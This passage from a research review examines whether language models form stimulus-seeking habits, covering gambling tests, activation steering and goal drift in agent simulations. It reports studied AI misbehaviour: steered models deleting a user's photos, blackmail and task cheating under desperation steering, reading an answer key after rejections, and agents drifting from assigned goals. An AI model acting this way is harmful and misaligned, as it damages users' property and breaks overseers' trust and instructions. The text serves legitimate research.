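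With variable bets, the share rose by an average of 58% after a single loss and 28% after a single win. With fixed bets, it rose by 10% after a loss, because a $10 bet is a larger part of a smaller balance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this effect and treat the share as a measure of exposure to risk, not purely of rising bets.

Counting falls as zero also makes a player who varies bets at random appear to raise them. Suppose a player with $100 tosses a coin each round to choose between betting $10 and $20. This player would show an average rise of about 40% after losing the first bet and about 17% after winning it. The models' figures of 58% and 28% are higher, but a player who chose at random from a wider range of bets would also score higher. The models' figures are therefore weak evidence that a loss caused a model to bet more.

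Llama's bets did grow as a share of its balance during a game. The average rank correlation between the round number and this share was 0.44 with variable bets and 0.11 with fixed bets. This measure has the same weakness, since the share can grow just because the balance shrinks. Comparing how many dollars the bet changes by after a loss and after a win, starting from the same balance, would be easier to interpret.

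The models' written reasoning gives some evidence of loss chasing. Lee and colleagues searched it for phrases about recovering losses. In five of the six models, such phrases appeared more often after a loss when bets were variable, by 4.8 to 17.7 percentage points. The researchers derived the phrases from Llama's answers and did not check the results against human judgments. A model that writes about winning its money back may also be reproducing the way people write about gambling, with little effect on its bets.

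Loss chasing doesn't fit stimulus-seeking well, because if a win were a reinforcer, a model should be more likely to bet again after winning than after losing, whatever the bet size. Llama behaved somewhat like this with a fixed $70 stake, usually stopping at its first loss. But a player who had concluded that the odds were bad would do the same.

### How much of the motive comes from the prompt

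Every prompt began by telling the model that it was playing a slot machine at a casino, so no model came across the machine during another task. Lee and colleagues then added up to five pieces of text: a request that the model set its own target, a request that it maximise its reward, a hint of a hidden pattern, the payout and the chance of winning. Models went bankrupt more often as the researchers added more of these, and the two requests had the largest effects.

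In a second game, asking the models to set a target changed how they bet. In each round, the model could leave or choose one of three gambles. One paid 1.8 times the stake with probability 0.5, another paid 3.6 times with probability 0.25, and the third paid 9 times with probability 0.1. All three lost 10% of the stake on average. When the prompt asked for a target, the models' overall bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to 36%, and they chose the riskiest gamble more often.

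A player with a target has good reason to choose the riskiest gamble. Suppose the player has $100, wants $180 and bets $10 at a time until reaching the target or going broke. With the safest of the three gambles, the player succeeds about 12% of the time. With the riskiest, a single win is worth $80, and the success rate is about 43%. In a losing game, many small bets usually use up the balance before it reaches the target. A model that takes large risks after setting a target may therefore be pursuing the target sensibly, even though it would have been better off leaving.

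Moving the target is harder to explain as following the prompt. The models were asked to set a target and make decisions based on it, so a model that keeps raising its target is not quite doing what it was asked. The models raised their target during play in about half of the games with a goal prompt, compared with 11–17% of games without one. When Lee and colleagues counted only targets that the models stated outright, the figures were 25–37% with a goal prompt and about zero without one.

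The effect of the goal prompt also varied widely between models. In the investment game, it raised GPT-4o-mini's bankruptcy rate from 16% to 50% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 51% to 68%. Llama's rate rose only from 7.0% to 10.8%, and Gemma's hardly changed. A tester could therefore reach very different conclusions about goal prompts depending on the model chosen.

Some results suggest that the prompt doesn't explain everything. Asking models to maximise the final balance did not by itself raise bankruptcies in the investment game. In a separate set of Llama games, the gap between fixed and variable bets remained even with the basic prompt, which contained no request to set a target or maximise anything. When models were shown an example game in which the player raised the bets, bankruptcies increased in only one of six combinations of commercial model and betting rule, so the models weren't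 just imitating an example.

But the basic prompt left out the odds, so a model may reasonably place a few bets to learn how often a machine pays, as in any bandit task. When Lee and colleagues told models to maximise expected value, the gap between fixed and variable bets narrowed in every model that had shown one, so the models could evidently gamble less when given a clear goal.

The prompts therefore account for much of the effect of targets, but not for the whole difference between fixed and variable bets. That difference isn't evidence of a stimulus-seeking habit, because betting was the task and a player may keep betting to win money, to reach a target or to act as a gambler would. To find out whether wins make betting attractive in itself, a tester would have to give the agent a different task, leave the slot machine available and see whether the agent returns to it after early wins.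 The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Lee and colleagues leave the largest models to future research.

### A direction that changes the bet

Lee and colleagues also looked for signs of risky betting inside the two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They tried to predict from these features what share of its balance the model would bet, after removing the effects of the balance and the round number. In the slot machine game, the features explained 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma and 11% in Llama. For the loss-chasing measure, they explained 6% in Gemma and 11% in Llama.

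These signals are weak, and a formula that predicted risk in the slot machine game failed in other gambling games. Steering the models along the direction that the predictions relied on did not change their bets.

A different direction did affect the bets. For each model, Lee and colleagues took the difference between its activations in rounds where it bet unusually high for its situation and rounds where it bet unusually low. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it bet more. Removing it lowered the average bet by 3.7% of the balance in Gemma and 5.2% in Llama. Random directions of the same size had smaller effects.

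The researchers had searched for the layers where this intervention worked best, which may make the effect look larger than it would elsewhere. In Gemma, directions from one game changed behaviour in another in seven of ten planned tests, one fewer than the researchers had required for success. The models seem to have an internal signal that helps set bet size and partly overlaps between games.

A model could have such a signal without ever growing more attracted to gambling, just as a person can decide to bet boldly without enjoying it. There would be better evidence that playing had changed the model's behaviour if the signal rose along this direction over successive rounds with the same balance, and rose more after wins than after losses.

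## Testing whether a model seeks or removes an induced internal state

In the image and slot machine experiments, models could choose what to look at or how much to bet, but not an internal state. To test whether a model seeks a state, researchers have to induce the state, let the model discover what leads to it, and see whether the model returns to it. They induce the state by steering the model's activations, which by itself adds nothing to the text the model reads.

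### From two compartments to two zones

Researchers use the place-preference test to find out whether an animal likes the effect of a drug. Over several sessions in a box with two different-looking compartments, the animal experiences the drug in one and an inactive injection in the other. Later, with no drug in its body, it explores the whole box. The drug has made its compartment attractive if the animal spends more time there, and aversive if the animal stays away.

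Berg and Kaiser replaced the compartments with meaningless zones that had labels such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". In each conversation, the model visited two zones six times each and wrote a few sentences about its experience on every visit. Berg and Kaiser steered the model during its visits to one of the zones, but not when they asked at the end which zone it would continue in.

To build the steering vector, the researchers collected short first-person passages about four positive states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four negative ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). They subtracted the model's average activation on the negative passages from its average on the positive ones, then removed the activation patterns that varied most among 96 neutral passages. The resulting vector represents valence, or how positive or negative a state is. The term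 does not imply that the model feels anything. The dose, or steering strength, ranged from −1 to +1, with 1 set at the greatest strength at which the model still wrote coherently.

Steering changed what the models wrote. OLMo-2-32B described a zone with negative steering as a place of crushing silence and menacing shadows, and one with positive steering as a forest path with birdsong. Unlike an animal in a compartment test, a model can read its own earlier descriptions when choosing a zone, so it might prefer the forest only because the description is more pleasant.

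### Separating the words from the cache

Berg and Kaiser measured preference with a choice margin:

$$m(c) = \log p_S(c) - \log p_U(c)$$

Here *c* is the KV cache, $p_S$ is the probability that the model names the zone with steering, and $p_U$ is the probability that it names the other zone. They calculated the margin twice for each conversation. The first calculation used the original cache, which the model had built up partly under steering. For the second, they ran exactly the same text through the model with no steering, which produced a fresh cache. Any preference that remains with the fresh cache must come from the words, and the difference between the two margins shows what the steering left behind in the cache:

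$$\Delta m = m(c_{\text{original}}) - m(c_{\text{reprocessed}})$$

Suppose that with the original cache the model is three times as likely to name the steered zone as the other zone, and with the fresh cache it is twice as likely. The margins are log 3 ≈ 1.10 and log 2 ≈ 0.69. The words then account for 0.69 of the 1.10 preference, and the cache accounts for the remaining 0.41, which multiplies the odds by 1.5.

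In OLMo, both parts grew as the dose became more positive. The part due to the cache did not seem to depend much on the emotional text that steering had produced. It was about the same size when the model wrote all its descriptions without steering and Berg and Kaiser steered it only while it reread them. The two estimates differed detectably in three models, by 11–16%. Even when the text described a zone favourably, negative steering during rereading could make the model choose the other one.

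### How specific the effect is

The cache had a reliable effect in OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. The last two are among the larger models in the set, so size alone does not seem to produce the effect.

Steering could have made a zone's label easier to repeat without making the zone more attractive. To check, Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would rather avoid. The effect reversed in all five models that had shown it, whereas a model that merely found one label easier to write would have given the same answer to both questions. In all seven models, the valence direction had a larger effect, averaged over the two questions, than any of 24 random directions. In Qwen3-32B, however, this result came entirely from the question about avoiding, and in Gemma the effect shrank at the strongest doses.

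Random directions have little meaning for a model, so Berg and Kaiser also built directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow. In the five models, these had smaller effects than valence. Some shifted the models' choices the same way whether they were added or subtracted, which suggests that models are slightly less likely to choose any zone where something has disturbed their processing. Most models could still repeat their first description of a zone word for word, so steering had not simply damaged their record of it.

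More visits under steering made the effect larger, as one would expect if exposure to a state builds an attraction to the place where it occurred. But when Berg and Kaiser held total steering constant, a single concentrated exposure tended to have a larger effect than several weaker ones, so the strength of each exposure seems to matter more than the number of exposures.

The test also ended once the model named a zone. Its choice did not bring the steering back, and it never learned that choosing a zone could do so. The experiment therefore shows that a state can change how attractive a label is, which is a necessary step towards seeking the state, but it does not show the model acting to obtain that state.

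### Another visitor's experience

If a model chose a zone because of how the visits had affected it, visits by someone else should matter less. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered the model while it read about her visits. This steering affected the model's own choice 1.08 times as much as steering during its own visits did in OLMo, 1.01 times as much in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 times as much in Llama.

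When the model and Maya both appeared as visitors in one conversation, the model's choice depended somewhat more on its own visits, and its prediction of Maya's choice depended more on hers. But steering changed its prediction for Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it changed the model's own choice, so the model must have treated the quality as belonging to the zone.

In the animal test, a rat that only watched another rat receive a drug would probably not gain the same preference as if it had received the drug itself. In a language model, however, the positive quality seems to attach to whatever the text is about. An agent could therefore come to favour a website after reading an enthusiastic description of it, without visiting it. Under the working definition, that would not count as a stimulus-seeking habit, because contact with the stimulus has to cause the rise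 in preference.

### Giving the model the switch

A more direct test is to let the model control the steering. Berg and Kaiser did this with OLMo, telling it that it was in a technical configuration session. The model wrote two replies without steering and two with an unexplained "adjustment", which was the valence vector at some dose. They then told it that the adjustment was gone and gave it two tools, one to apply the adjustment to its next reply at a strength it chose and one to clear it. In each of eight rounds, the model reported how things were going and could call either tool. The first round had no steering, but from the second round on, the steering returned unless the model intervened.

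If the positive state acted as a reinforcer, OLMo should have switched it back on. At the full positive dose, it did so in the first round of 13.5% of conversations. But it also called the tool in 10% of conversations when its earlier replies had not been steered, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Those calls can't reflect a preference for the state, because OLMo had not yet encountered it. They probably reflect how often it tries an undocumented tool. The rate after steering in random directions was 6.5%, significantly lower than 13.5% (p = 0.03), perhaps because random steering discourages use of the tool.

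The rates of 13.5% and 10% correspond to 27 and 20 of the 200 conversations in each condition. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to +10 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a strong attraction but not a modest one. The model also rarely switched on the positive steering in later rounds, so its use of the tool did not build up as a habit would.

Removal was much more common. OLMo cleared negative steering on about 35% of turns at the full dose and about 21% at half the dose, compared with 4–5% for positive steering and about 7% for random directions. In one conversation, it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, but it called the clearing tool in the same turn, so a tester who relied on its statement would have missed the behaviour.

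The two rates are not directly comparable. Negative steering was still active when OLMo decided whether to clear it, but positive steering was off when OLMo first decided whether to bring it back. Seeking therefore required the model to connect a past state with a tool, while removal could be an immediate reaction. The asymmetry still agrees with the earlier experiment by Keeling's group, in which some models gave up points to avoid a described pain but not to gain a described pleasure.

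The negative steering also made OLMo write gloomy text, which stayed in its context. A model whose last reply was full of dread might call a tool with "reset" in its name to repair its output. Berg and Kaiser did not separate the effect of the words from that of the cache in this test, and they ran it on only one model. A suitable control would insert the same gloomy replies without steering. If the model called the tool just as often, the text alone would explain the removals.

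### Self-steering after repeated rejection

OLMo was not told what its adjustment would do. In a related experiment that Berg and Kaiser describe, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B steering tools with descriptive names, such as "focused", "creative", "calm" and "melancholic". The models never used the tools spontaneously in about 1,000 runs on school mathematics problems. If they had enjoyed using the tools for their own sake, they would presumably have called them a few times.

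The researchers then had a simulated user reject every answer for five rounds, whether or not it was right. The smaller model now steered itself in about 10% of runs when the user was neutral or aggressive, and in up to 68% when the user was sarcastic. The larger model's rate stayed below 10%.

The models mostly chose "focused" and "creative", which are reasonable choices for someone who keeps getting a problem wrong. The smaller model's second most frequent choice, "dumbed down", is harder to see as an attempt to do better. It never chose that tool when it could explore freely with no task. Rejection evidently changed what it selected, but the tool names alone may have guided it. A model continuing a story about a frustrated worker might also have the worker take something to dull their mind.

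The free exploration comes closer to a test for seeking, because the models could choose the same vector again after being steered with it. A placebo version gave them the same tools but no steering. Both models acted intoxicated on the placebo, so their descriptions of an effect are not evidence that one occurred. The smaller model chose negative vectors about three times as often with real steering as with the placebo. A melancholic vector causes a model to produce more words related to melancholy, which could make it more likely to name the melancholic tool again. Repeated dosing can therefore increase even if the state isn't attractive to the model, and a tester has to rule this out before calling the repetition a preference.

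### A pain direction and two buttons

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain distinct from fear and other negative states. They wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories described physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and the other five described things people might confuse with pain, such as threats or painless bodily sensations. In each of 25 open-weight models, they computed a pain direction by subtracting the average activation on the non-pain sentences from the average on the pain sentences.

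Adding this direction while a model completed neutral sentences, such as one about putting an object in a drawer, made it write about worthlessness and failure, but it rarely mentioned a body. In *What the 'AI Torture Chamber' Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, Salvaggio (2026) finds this unsurprising because the sentences used to derive the direction included grief, humiliation and repeated failure.

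Tagliabue and colleagues then borrowed a method from research on animals that take painkillers. They told steered models that they had two buttons and made them name one. In one pair, one button "relieves your pain" and the other flips a switch connected to nothing. In other pairs, the relief button would also cause harm, such as deleting the user's files or the photos of the user's children. Sometimes the relief button turned the steering off, and sometimes it secretly did nothing. An animal in pain should keep taking an ineffective painkiller and stop once an effective one has worked.

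The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models to stop denying that they had internal states, because the original larger models hardly engaged with the task. Under the pain direction, the 32B model chose to delete the photos for relief in 55% of first choices, compared with 15% under random directions and 0% without steering. It pressed that button again in 24% of trials if the button had worked and in 94% if it hadn't. These results looked very much like the behavior of a model that would harm people to end its pain.

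The first version of the paper, from September 2026, drew that conclusion, and its title ended with "act to relieve it". The October version's title ends with "Act on It". Salvaggio points out that the researchers withdrew the claim about relief, but headlines repeating it stayed online, including one in The Independent.

### Why the button presses were not a search for relief

Further experiments with the 32B model overturned the original interpretation. When the researchers described a button only as deleting the photos, without mentioning relief, the steered model chose it over the useless switch in 75% of trials. When they promised relief for the same deletion, the rate fell to 55%. When relief didn't require deleting the photos and the alternative was the useless switch, the steered model chose relief in 56% of trials, compared with 86% for the unsteered model and 81% for one under random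 steering. A model seeking relief should have chosen deletion more often when it was promised relief, and should have chosen relief without deletion more often than the other two did.

The repeated presses also have a simpler explanation. Without steering, the 32B model almost never chooses to delete the photos. A working button turned the steering off, so the model mostly returned to its normal behaviour and stopped pressing. A fake button left the steering on, so the model kept making the kind of choice that steering produces. If this explanation is right, the difference between working and fake buttons should also appear with steering directions unrelated to pain, and it did. In the choice immediately after the first press, the gap was 58 percentage points under the pain direction and 52 under random directions.

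The table gives the 32B model's first choices in several of the later tests, in which no button promised relief.

| Option chosen | No steering | Random directions | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, not do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights, not do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, not turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
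| Delete the user's photos, not the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| End the conversation, not continue it | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |

The pain direction's effect on destructive choices was specific, since few of 100 further random directions matched it. But the model rarely ended the conversation, which was the most obvious exit. Its answers also didn't show a clear preference for harm. When asked which of two buttons would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. Steering left its factual accuracy unchanged at 69%. The steering seems to have made the model more likely to name the harmful option while weakening whatever normally holds it back.

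*Steering, not relief-seeking*, an independent replication by J. E. Allchin, A. E. Allchin and J. J. Allchin, followed within weeks of the first version. According to Tagliabue and colleagues, the replication also found that the choices do not depend on a promise of relief.

Tagliabue and colleagues also gave OLMo the clearing tool from Berg and Kaiser's experiment. OLMo used it to remove the pain direction on 2–5% of turns and random directions on 7–9%. Archived runs with the negative valence direction had removal rates of 21–35%, but the researchers did not test the pain and valence directions side by side. Two other models never called the tool in about 1,400 steered turns each, even when they described their state as crushing and oppressive. Gloomy text is therefore not always enough to make a model use such a tool, which counts somewhat against the idea that OLMo only reacted to its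 own words. This evidence is weak, however, because those two models may have learned to disregard questions about their internal states.

The researchers suggest that the direction might correspond to a passive response to pain, like that of animals that stop trying to escape shocks after receiving ones they could not control. It might also just overload the model's decision-making. The narrow range of effective strengths makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first in the list.

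The same mistake could easily occur in a test for stimulus-seeking. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files when offered another look at an attractive image. It might have deleted them to see the image, or earlier images in its context might have weakened its reluctance to delete files. To distinguish these explanations, the tester should show the agent the same images and then give it the option to delete the files with nothing in return. This control would also help interpret the slight rise in compliance that Ren's group found with euphoric images.

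### Maze training and an existing direction

Steering experiments don't show whether reward itself produces such states. Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov examined this by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a maze, in an experiment that Williams describes in detail. The model read only which symbols lay to the north, east, south and west, and answered with a direction. One emoji brought a reward, another brought a penalty, and a third marked ordinary path, where each step brought a very small penalty. The researchers chose emojis with no positive or negative associations of their own.

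After training, the researchers averaged the model's activations over routes that ended on the rewarded emoji and subtracted the average over other routes. They did the same for the penalised emoji. The two directions were almost exactly opposite, suggesting that the model represented success and failure along a single axis. Position on this axis also correlated with success on unrelated mathematics and problem-solving questions. Steering towards the failure end made the model backtrack and refuse more, use more negative words and report less confidence in its answers. Steering towards the success end had the opposite effects.

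Steering had the same effects on a copy of the model that had never seen the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that the line, which they call a functional welfare axis, existed before the maze training, which linked the emojis to it. Berg and Kaiser's comparison of OLMo's training stages fits this account. The valence direction hardly changed between the base model and its later versions, but it came to influence choices mainly during preference optimisation. Training apparently taught OLMo to act on a distinction between good and bad that it already represented.

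Both results concern changes to a model's weights. To test whether the maze result extends to a single context, a researcher could give a model with fixed weights a long record of moves and rewards that uses new emojis. If the rewarded emoji then activated the success end of the axis and the model moved towards it, rewards in the context would have linked a new stimulus to the same axis. That outcome is far from certain, because most models changed their choices little when researchers flipped the scores in their context.

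### Acting on the world and acting on one's own state

Williams draws on the maze experiment, the preference measurements by Ren's group and Anthropic's research on emotion representations to ask what would show that a model has functional valence. This means having states that do what pleasure and displeasure do, whether or not anyone feels them. One requirement is that a pleasant state should motivate the model to get more of whatever caused it, and an unpleasant state should motivate it to get less.

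Williams distinguishes two ways that valence motivates people. It can lead them to act on the world, as when someone takes another spoonful of a blackberry crumble they enjoy or avoids a pan that burned their hand. It can also lead them to act on the feeling itself, as when someone takes a painkiller for a headache without treating its cause, or orders a second beer to prolong the pleasant effect of the first. Philosophers disagree about which kind of motivation is more basic.

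An agent that reopens an entertaining page is directing its action at the world. So is an agent that prefers a zone because it represents the zone as good, and the results with Maya and Sam support that interpretation of the place-preference test. In a further test with OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B, Berg and Kaiser asked whether the model would go back to a zone, to the thoughts it had there, or to the way it had felt there. Steering did not consistently affect the answers about thoughts and feelings more than those about the zone. OLMo's removal of negative steering is the best candidate for an action directed at a model's own state, provided the model was not just correcting its text.

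Williams argues that other mental states could produce much of the same evidence. A model might believe something is valuable, want an outcome without finding anything pleasant, or portray a character in pain. Anthropic's emotion research gives a reason for caution, because steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards either happiness or sadness made it less likely to use blackmail. If valence drove that behaviour, opposite emotions should have had opposite effects.

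The working definition of a stimulus-seeking habit avoids part of this dispute. It covers an agent that seeks a page because it judges the page to be good, and one that seeks it while playing a character who loves jokes, as long as contact with the page increased the seeking. But the remedy still depends on whether the agent seeks the page itself or a state the page induces. Removing the page would stop an agent that seeks the page, but an agent that seeks the state would look for another way to reach it, such as a different entertaining site.

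### Effects that matter whatever is felt

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue that safety researchers need not wait for the dispute to be settled. If a state predicts when a model will behave badly, they should measure it even if the model feels nothing. Their strongest examples come from steering. In Anthropic's research, steering Claude towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22% to 72%, and its rate of cheating on tasks from 5% to 70%, while its instructions and situation stayed the same.

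Jhaveri and colleagues accept that states which arise without steering are weaker and less consistent. In *The Pain Axis*, for example, conversations in which a user insulted or dismissed the model activated the pain direction, but the model then chose the purely harmful button in 0 of 560 trials. Nobody steers an ordinary agent, so effects that appear only under steering are weak evidence of what will happen during a normal run.

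Their own experiment therefore used no steering. They rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, one of the two models without a reliable effect in Berg and Kaiser's main test. The rejections raised several measures of the model's frustration and made it break rules more often. For example, it read an answer key 38 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking, even when the history of rejections was identical. But repeated rejection also gives a model a practical reason to look up the answer, so frustration may accompany the rule-breaking without causing it.

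Whatever the cause, earlier events in the context changed what the model did next. Jhaveri and colleagues recommend evaluating models after histories of success and of failure, because a test on a fresh model covers only one condition. An agent might ignore a tool that returns jokes at the start of a run and call it repeatedly after 20 rejected answers. To separate the effect of the jokes from that of the rejections, a tester could give agents the same 20 rejections, show jokes to half of them along the way and dull status messages to the rest, and then compare how often each group called the tool.

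## Looking for habits in long agent runs

Most of the experiments so far gave a model little to do except choose. If an agent in the middle of a long task starts doing something else, it may be seeking an input it has come to prefer, copying its earlier actions, or losing track of its goal. Researchers have mostly studied the third possibility, an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions, which they call goal drift.

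### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a fictional investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step was a trading quarter, in which the agent saw new prices and used tools to buy and sell shares. One group of shares suited the agent's goal, and the other suited a competing goal such as profit.

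The researchers then pressured the agent with news articles about the success of rival funds and emails in which investors and employees complained about the fund's direction. No message explicitly told the agent to change its goal. Once the agent began to depart from the goal, further articles praised the new strategy.

They scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without pressure:

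$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_e$ is the fraction of the available budget that the agent invested in shares suited to its goal during the run, and $\phi_b$ is the same fraction in the baseline. If the agent invested 90% of its budget in low-emission companies without pressure and 65% with it, the score is 0.25. A second score measures inaction, where the agent kept unsuitable shares that it should have sold.

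Both scores count drift in the other direction as zero, so random variation between runs can look like a little drift. Suppose an agent is equally likely to invest 80% or 100% of its budget as instructed, with or without pressure. A quarter of the comparisons would pair a 100% baseline with an 80% run, and the average score would be 0.05.

The actual scores were much larger. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 quarters of pressure. With emissions as the goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The drift nearly disappeared when the agents were told that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" and that they should completely ignore the other. The drift apparently came from the models interpreting the plainer prompt as leaving room for the investors' wishes, rather than from attraction.

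In a harder version, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary step, for example until the fund reached a certain size, and then had to notice that the step was complete and return to cutting emissions. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted far less. Even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, its only fault was keeping slightly too many of the old shares, and its purchases never received a drift score above zero in 240 runs.

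Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action, and an agent that fails to sell its shares in an oil company is not seeking them out. When the researchers asked the agents at the end of a run what goal they were following, the answers matched the scores. Under the hardest condition, GPT-4o mini named a goal close to the competing one in a large majority of its runs, so it seems to have replaced its goal. An agent with a habit might well state the right goal and still keep returning to something else.

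### What the drifting agents were copying

Arike and colleagues tested whether the agent drifts from its instructions simply because they end up far back in the context. They replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone does not explain it. They then restored the original messages sent to the agent but replaced the agent's own replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these random replies in the context.

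This result suggests copying, but the score exaggerates how much the agents' goals changed. An agent that imitates random strings cannot call its trading tools, and the scoring counts that failure as maximum drift. Most of the correlations with the original drift were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

Copying can also help an agent that faces pressure but no change of goal, because repeating its sensible early purchases will keep it following its goal to the end. The same tendency becomes harmful when the right action changes, which may be why the agents had more trouble returning to an old goal than resisting a stream of complaints. So until the situation changes, a tester who sees steady behaviour over a long run can't tell whether the agent is still pursuing its goal or repeating itself.

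The articles praising the new strategy could have acted as reinforcers, so some of the drift might be learning from approval. Nobody has measured how much. The praise arrived together with the other pressures, and the researchers did not compare it with neutral news or with praise for sticking to the goal.

### Continuing another agent's drift

Newer models drift much less under this kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading task with a stronger prompt and found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Only the older GPT-4o mini still drifted.

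The researchers then gave the newer models GPT-4o mini's drifted history and had them continue it for ten steps. They scored the portfolio as it stood at each step, so that an agent could recover fully:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{suited}} - B_{\text{unsuited}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

$B$ is the money in each group of shares. If 70% of the money is in suitable shares and 30% is in unsuitable ones, the score is 0.3.

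Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had difficulty pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the inherited history also included a long temporary phase with a different goal.

A model that takes over a run computes its own KV cache from the text, so the transcript was enough to pass on the drift, and none of GPT-4o mini's internal state could have carried over. The inheriting models also hadn't been through the events that caused GPT-4o mini to drift, so a preference acquired through contact is an unlikely explanation. However, the test under pressure used only one GPT-4o mini run, and a different history might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

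In many of the failures, models again did not undo what had been done earlier. When the history included a change of goal, most models spent their new quarterly budgets on the right shares but did not sell the wrong ones. GPT-5-mini behaved similarly unless the prompt said explicitly that existing holdings counted as part of the budget.

A further test used each model's own history. The model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched. This looks more like a habit, because the first two models continued an action that no longer served their goal. But they may have missed the edited prompt or given it less weight than the long history, and neither explanation requires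 that earlier success made profit attractive to them.

The results also depend on the task. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, agents sorted a queue of patients in an emergency department, and most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's history. Sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio with many tools.

### Repetition and lost goals

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) divides drift into two kinds. In commitment drift, the intention drops out of the agent's later contexts. In binding drift, the agent keeps its goal but attaches it to the wrong object. An agent that keeps opening an entertaining website could be showing either kind, since the report it was writing may have vanished from its notes, or the agent may have mistaken the site for a source it needs.

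Arjmandi built an agent for simple interactive games in which ordinary program code stores the plan and controls what the model may treat as established. Switching this store off raised the rate at which the agent abandoned planned steps from zero to 100%, while binding errors stayed at zero.

The contrast is less informative than it looks. To measure abandonment without a store, the program worked out in the background what the full system would have planned but didn't show the agent, so the agent was counted as abandoning a plan it had never seen. The code also prevented binding errors, so their absence doesn't show that the two kinds of drift are independent in ordinary agents. The main comparison used three runs per condition on one game, the measure was undefined in one of them, and no agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs. The distinction is still useful to a tester, because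 restating the goal should stop the drift in an agent that has lost the goal but not in one that is seeking something else.

Repetition can also come from a step in the task itself. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that found the actress it needed with its first search, then ran three more searches on the same film. In a team of agents, the agent assigned to check answers kept rejecting ones that were already good enough. Shen and colleagues attribute both behaviors to a temporary subgoal displacing the overall goal. Nothing suggests that the film itself attracted the agent, and a search on any other subject might have gone the same way.

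Some loops begin with other people's messages. In the original trading simulation, coworkers sent the agent distracting technical questions. Menon and colleagues left these questions out because in early tests they often led to long loops of replies and added little to goal drift. An agent that answers every message may spend much of its run replying even if it doesn't prefer conversation to its work.

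Menon and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, as evidence that even capable models can fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Explaining such a failure requires examining what the agent repeated and what response it got each time, because a low final balance could equally result from confusion, a loop or a fixation.

People also persist too long with what they have started. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game where players choose a goal and can switch when another becomes better. People in the original experiment stayed with a goal long after it had stopped being the best choice, and GPT-5 persisted even more. Another model, Centaur, switched more often than the game required. A tester needs to know how persistent a model is with dull activities before interpreting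 its persistence with a pleasant one.

### Agents with no task

When an agent has no task, it cannot lose track of a goal, and its behavior reveals more about its own tendencies. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note to itself, and the program started it again with its full history. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply.

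The agents fell into three patterns. Some set themselves a project, some ran experiments on their own behaviour, and some wrote philosophy about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent started with ant colonies, devised an algorithm in which ants leave a repellent scent as well as an attractive one, wrote a program to test it and looked for bugs in the code. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs, while Grok 4 showed a different pattern each time.

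Chance is an unlikely explanation for this consistency, even with only three runs per model. If each run had been equally likely to follow any of the patterns, at least three of the six models would each have followed a single pattern in all three runs only about 2% of the time. The patterns probably come from training, as Szeider suggests. If an agent writes philosophy from its first cycle, we can explain that tendency without anything that happened during the run.

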